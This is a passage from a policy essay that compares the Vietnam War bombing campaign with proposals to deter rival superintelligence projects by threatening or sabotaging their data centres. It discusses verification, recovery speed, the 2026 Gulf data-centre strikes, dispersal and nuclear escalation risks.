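Covert attacks would be even harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, which is plausible if the deterrent is fear of losing the project. But sabotage is a poor way to explain a red line. Engineers who took it for a technical fault would receive no message, and a government with several rivals might blame the wrong one. The attacker could reveal itself privately, but it would then lose some of the protection of secrecy.

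### Proving that a project has stopped

The two sides would also need a way to show that the target had complied. American analysts took months to detect a rise in infiltration into South Vietnam. A fall might have been just as hard to confirm, which would have kept Washington from rewarding it quickly.

Large data centres are easier to see than soldiers on a jungle trail, but shutting them may not stop the work their computers do. Inspectors could confirm that a building was shut, but they would have more trouble showing that nobody had kept a copy of a powerful model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries might have to delete advanced systems and return to weaker ones, and that the deletion appears difficult to verify. If a surviving system could automate research, its owner might recover quickly even with few computers.

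Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the threat to get its inspectors in but can't make a precise threat until it can see inside its rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with each country's own spying and develop into formal verification, because states rarely agree to intrusive checks without a strong reason. That could happen, but states would then make their first threats when their information was poorest.

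A state threatening a rival's AI projects can offer a better reward for compliance than Washington could offer Hanoi. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews the debate using the example of China threatening American projects. If China were worried enough to attack, it might also agree to limit its own AI work in return for Washington slowing down. Johnson offered Hanoi development money and an end to the bombing, but he could not offer a matching sacrifice over South Vietnam without giving up his own aim.

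### Time may be more expensive

Rolling Thunder took almost 32 months to reach the airfield at Phuc Yen, which gave North Vietnam time to prepare. An AI programme might gain much more from a similar delay. If a company is now improving its models twice as fast as before, 32 months would bring more than five years of progress at the old pace. METR's lowest and highest multiples for this speed-up would give about three years and almost eight. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

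These figures come from one company and mostly from tasks with clear answers, and the multiple fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. A company under attack would also be unlikely to keep up its normal pace. Still, there is reason to expect lost time to matter more here than it did in Vietnam, because better models help researchers build their successors, while North Vietnam's hidden fuel did not help it make more fuel. An attacker that waited might face a programme able to recover faster from the same strike.

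Waiting could also help the attacker if it had an AI programme. Delaney notes that defending data centres would take time, effort and money, and that China, if it were behind, might use that time to catch up. A country without a serious programme could only hope that delay would bring better intelligence or an agreement.

### The Gulf strikes of 2026

Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, points out that the first deliberate physical attacks on private companies' data centres came during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute.

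*Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes moderate damage but extensive disruption, including to banks and consumer services. The Amazon sites in both countries were still offline more than six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). A modern data centre is much harder to replace than a bombed bridge was in North Vietnam, so the strikes are good evidence that such buildings are vulnerable.

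Iran's strikes on commercial cloud sites are not evidence that attacking such sites changes a government's policy, because Iran does not seem to have demanded that anyone end an AI project. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to hurt America's Gulf partners, disrupt daily life and perhaps learn about or weaken military computing. On 11 March a strike hit a data centre linked to an Iranian bank in Tehran, and that day an Iranian outlet listed 29 technology sites as future targets.

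Iran then threatened a major AI project by name when its armed forces released a video in April showing what they said was the site of Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials now expect to spread most of the project across the country. They are also considering air defences and putting some facilities underground. The first phase is expected to continue with added protection, and the Emirati company leading the project said work was going as planned.

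Hanoi had reacted to bombing in much the same way, by dispersing what it could and carrying on. The Emirati plans also complicate two of Hendrycks and Khoja's arguments. They write that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. That may well be true of the biggest, but a government could still bury some sites and scatter others. They also argue that a state would confirm its hostile intentions if it hardened its projects while rejecting inspections and ignoring milder attacks. But the UAE had an obvious defensive reason to harden its sites after Iranian drones had hit two of them. In a crisis, an attacker could easily mistake protection against its own attacks for a bid for dominance.

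### Suppliers and protected places

North Vietnam's allies replaced most of what American aircraft destroyed, but an AI programme might find replacements harder to get. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the supply chain for the best AI hardware as so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. A country that depended on imported chips would be more exposed than North Vietnam, whose allies had plenty of trucks and guns to send.

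A rich country with its own access to chips could rebuild, however, and some computing work can move abroad. After the strikes in the Gulf, Amazon advised customers to shift their work to data centres outside the conflict area. Moving a bank's records is easier than moving the training of a frontier model, which needs a large number of scarce chips working together. Still, the attacker might have to cut off foreign computing as well, which would bring other governments into the dispute.

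The proposal to build data centres in remote places partly addresses the problem of protected areas. If AI sites stood alone in the desert, an attacker would not face Johnson's choice between sparing valuable targets and bombing a city.

The country under threat decides where to build its data centres. Delaney lists remote sites among the policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, but a government determined to keep its project going would have reason to mix AI work with civilian services instead. Many data centres are already in populated areas. Balents counts more than 300 in three counties of Northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon. RUSI adds that outsiders cannot reliably tell how much of a commercial site's work is military.

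### Delay without persuasion

Vietnam may be a poor guide if the attacker only wants to delay an AI programme. The war in the South could continue without the North's factories, so Rolling Thunder had to change Hanoi's mind. A frontier AI project depends directly on its largest data centres, so disabling them would slow it even if its government did not change its mind.

This also weakens the case for keeping the best targets as hostages. American officials could spare North Vietnam's industry in 1965 without letting Hanoi do much more in the South. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) observes that data centres "can be held hostage", but an attacker that spared a rival's main data centre would let the project it feared continue.

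A strike on a building may only delay an AI programme, because the algorithms, copies of the models and most of the staff remain available for the next attempt. MIRI reports that in war games, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both kept advancing, though more slowly. These exercises are few and depend on what the players assume, but the pattern resembles a bombing campaign that makes fighting harder for the enemy without ending the war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. The attacker would therefore need a plan for using the months it gained.

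Delaney estimates the chances of delay and persuasion separately. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it did, he puts the chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that Washington would then back down at 60 per cent. Multiplying all three gives his overall figure of about 25 per cent. The first two alone give a 42 per cent chance of a substantial delay, whether or not Washington gave in. These figures are one researcher's judgments, with no data behind them.

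### A target that can strike back

North Vietnam could not attack the United States, so Johnson worried about how China and the Soviet Union would react. In a confrontation between the United States and China, the country under attack would have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would probably be more provocative. They think China's leaders might risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

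Small steps make much more sense against a nuclear-armed opponent. The strongest argument for a heavy first blow in 1965 was that North Vietnam's defences were still weak, but an early blow against AI data centres would leave an opponent's nuclear forces in place. Delaney argues that starting with small attacks would leave time to negotiate and would show that the attacker was serious, especially if earlier warnings had failed. China's conduct during the Vietnam War gives some support to this approach, because Beijing did not widen the war as American bombing slowly approached its border.

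However, caution would weaken the threat, as it did for Johnson. A state that feared nuclear retaliation would struggle to make the threat of its most severe attacks believable, and a rival that noticed might decide it could endure the lesser ones. The rival could also promise severe retaliation for any attack, an option that Wildeford and Delaney discuss and call risky.

Even a carefully explained escalation ladder might not keep a crisis under control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could turn a minor confrontation into a major war, skipping the intermediate steps. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race for superintelligence would create much of this danger anyway, and that agreed limits would make early or mistaken attacks less likely. Their argument is strongest if governments agree on the limits before the first attack.
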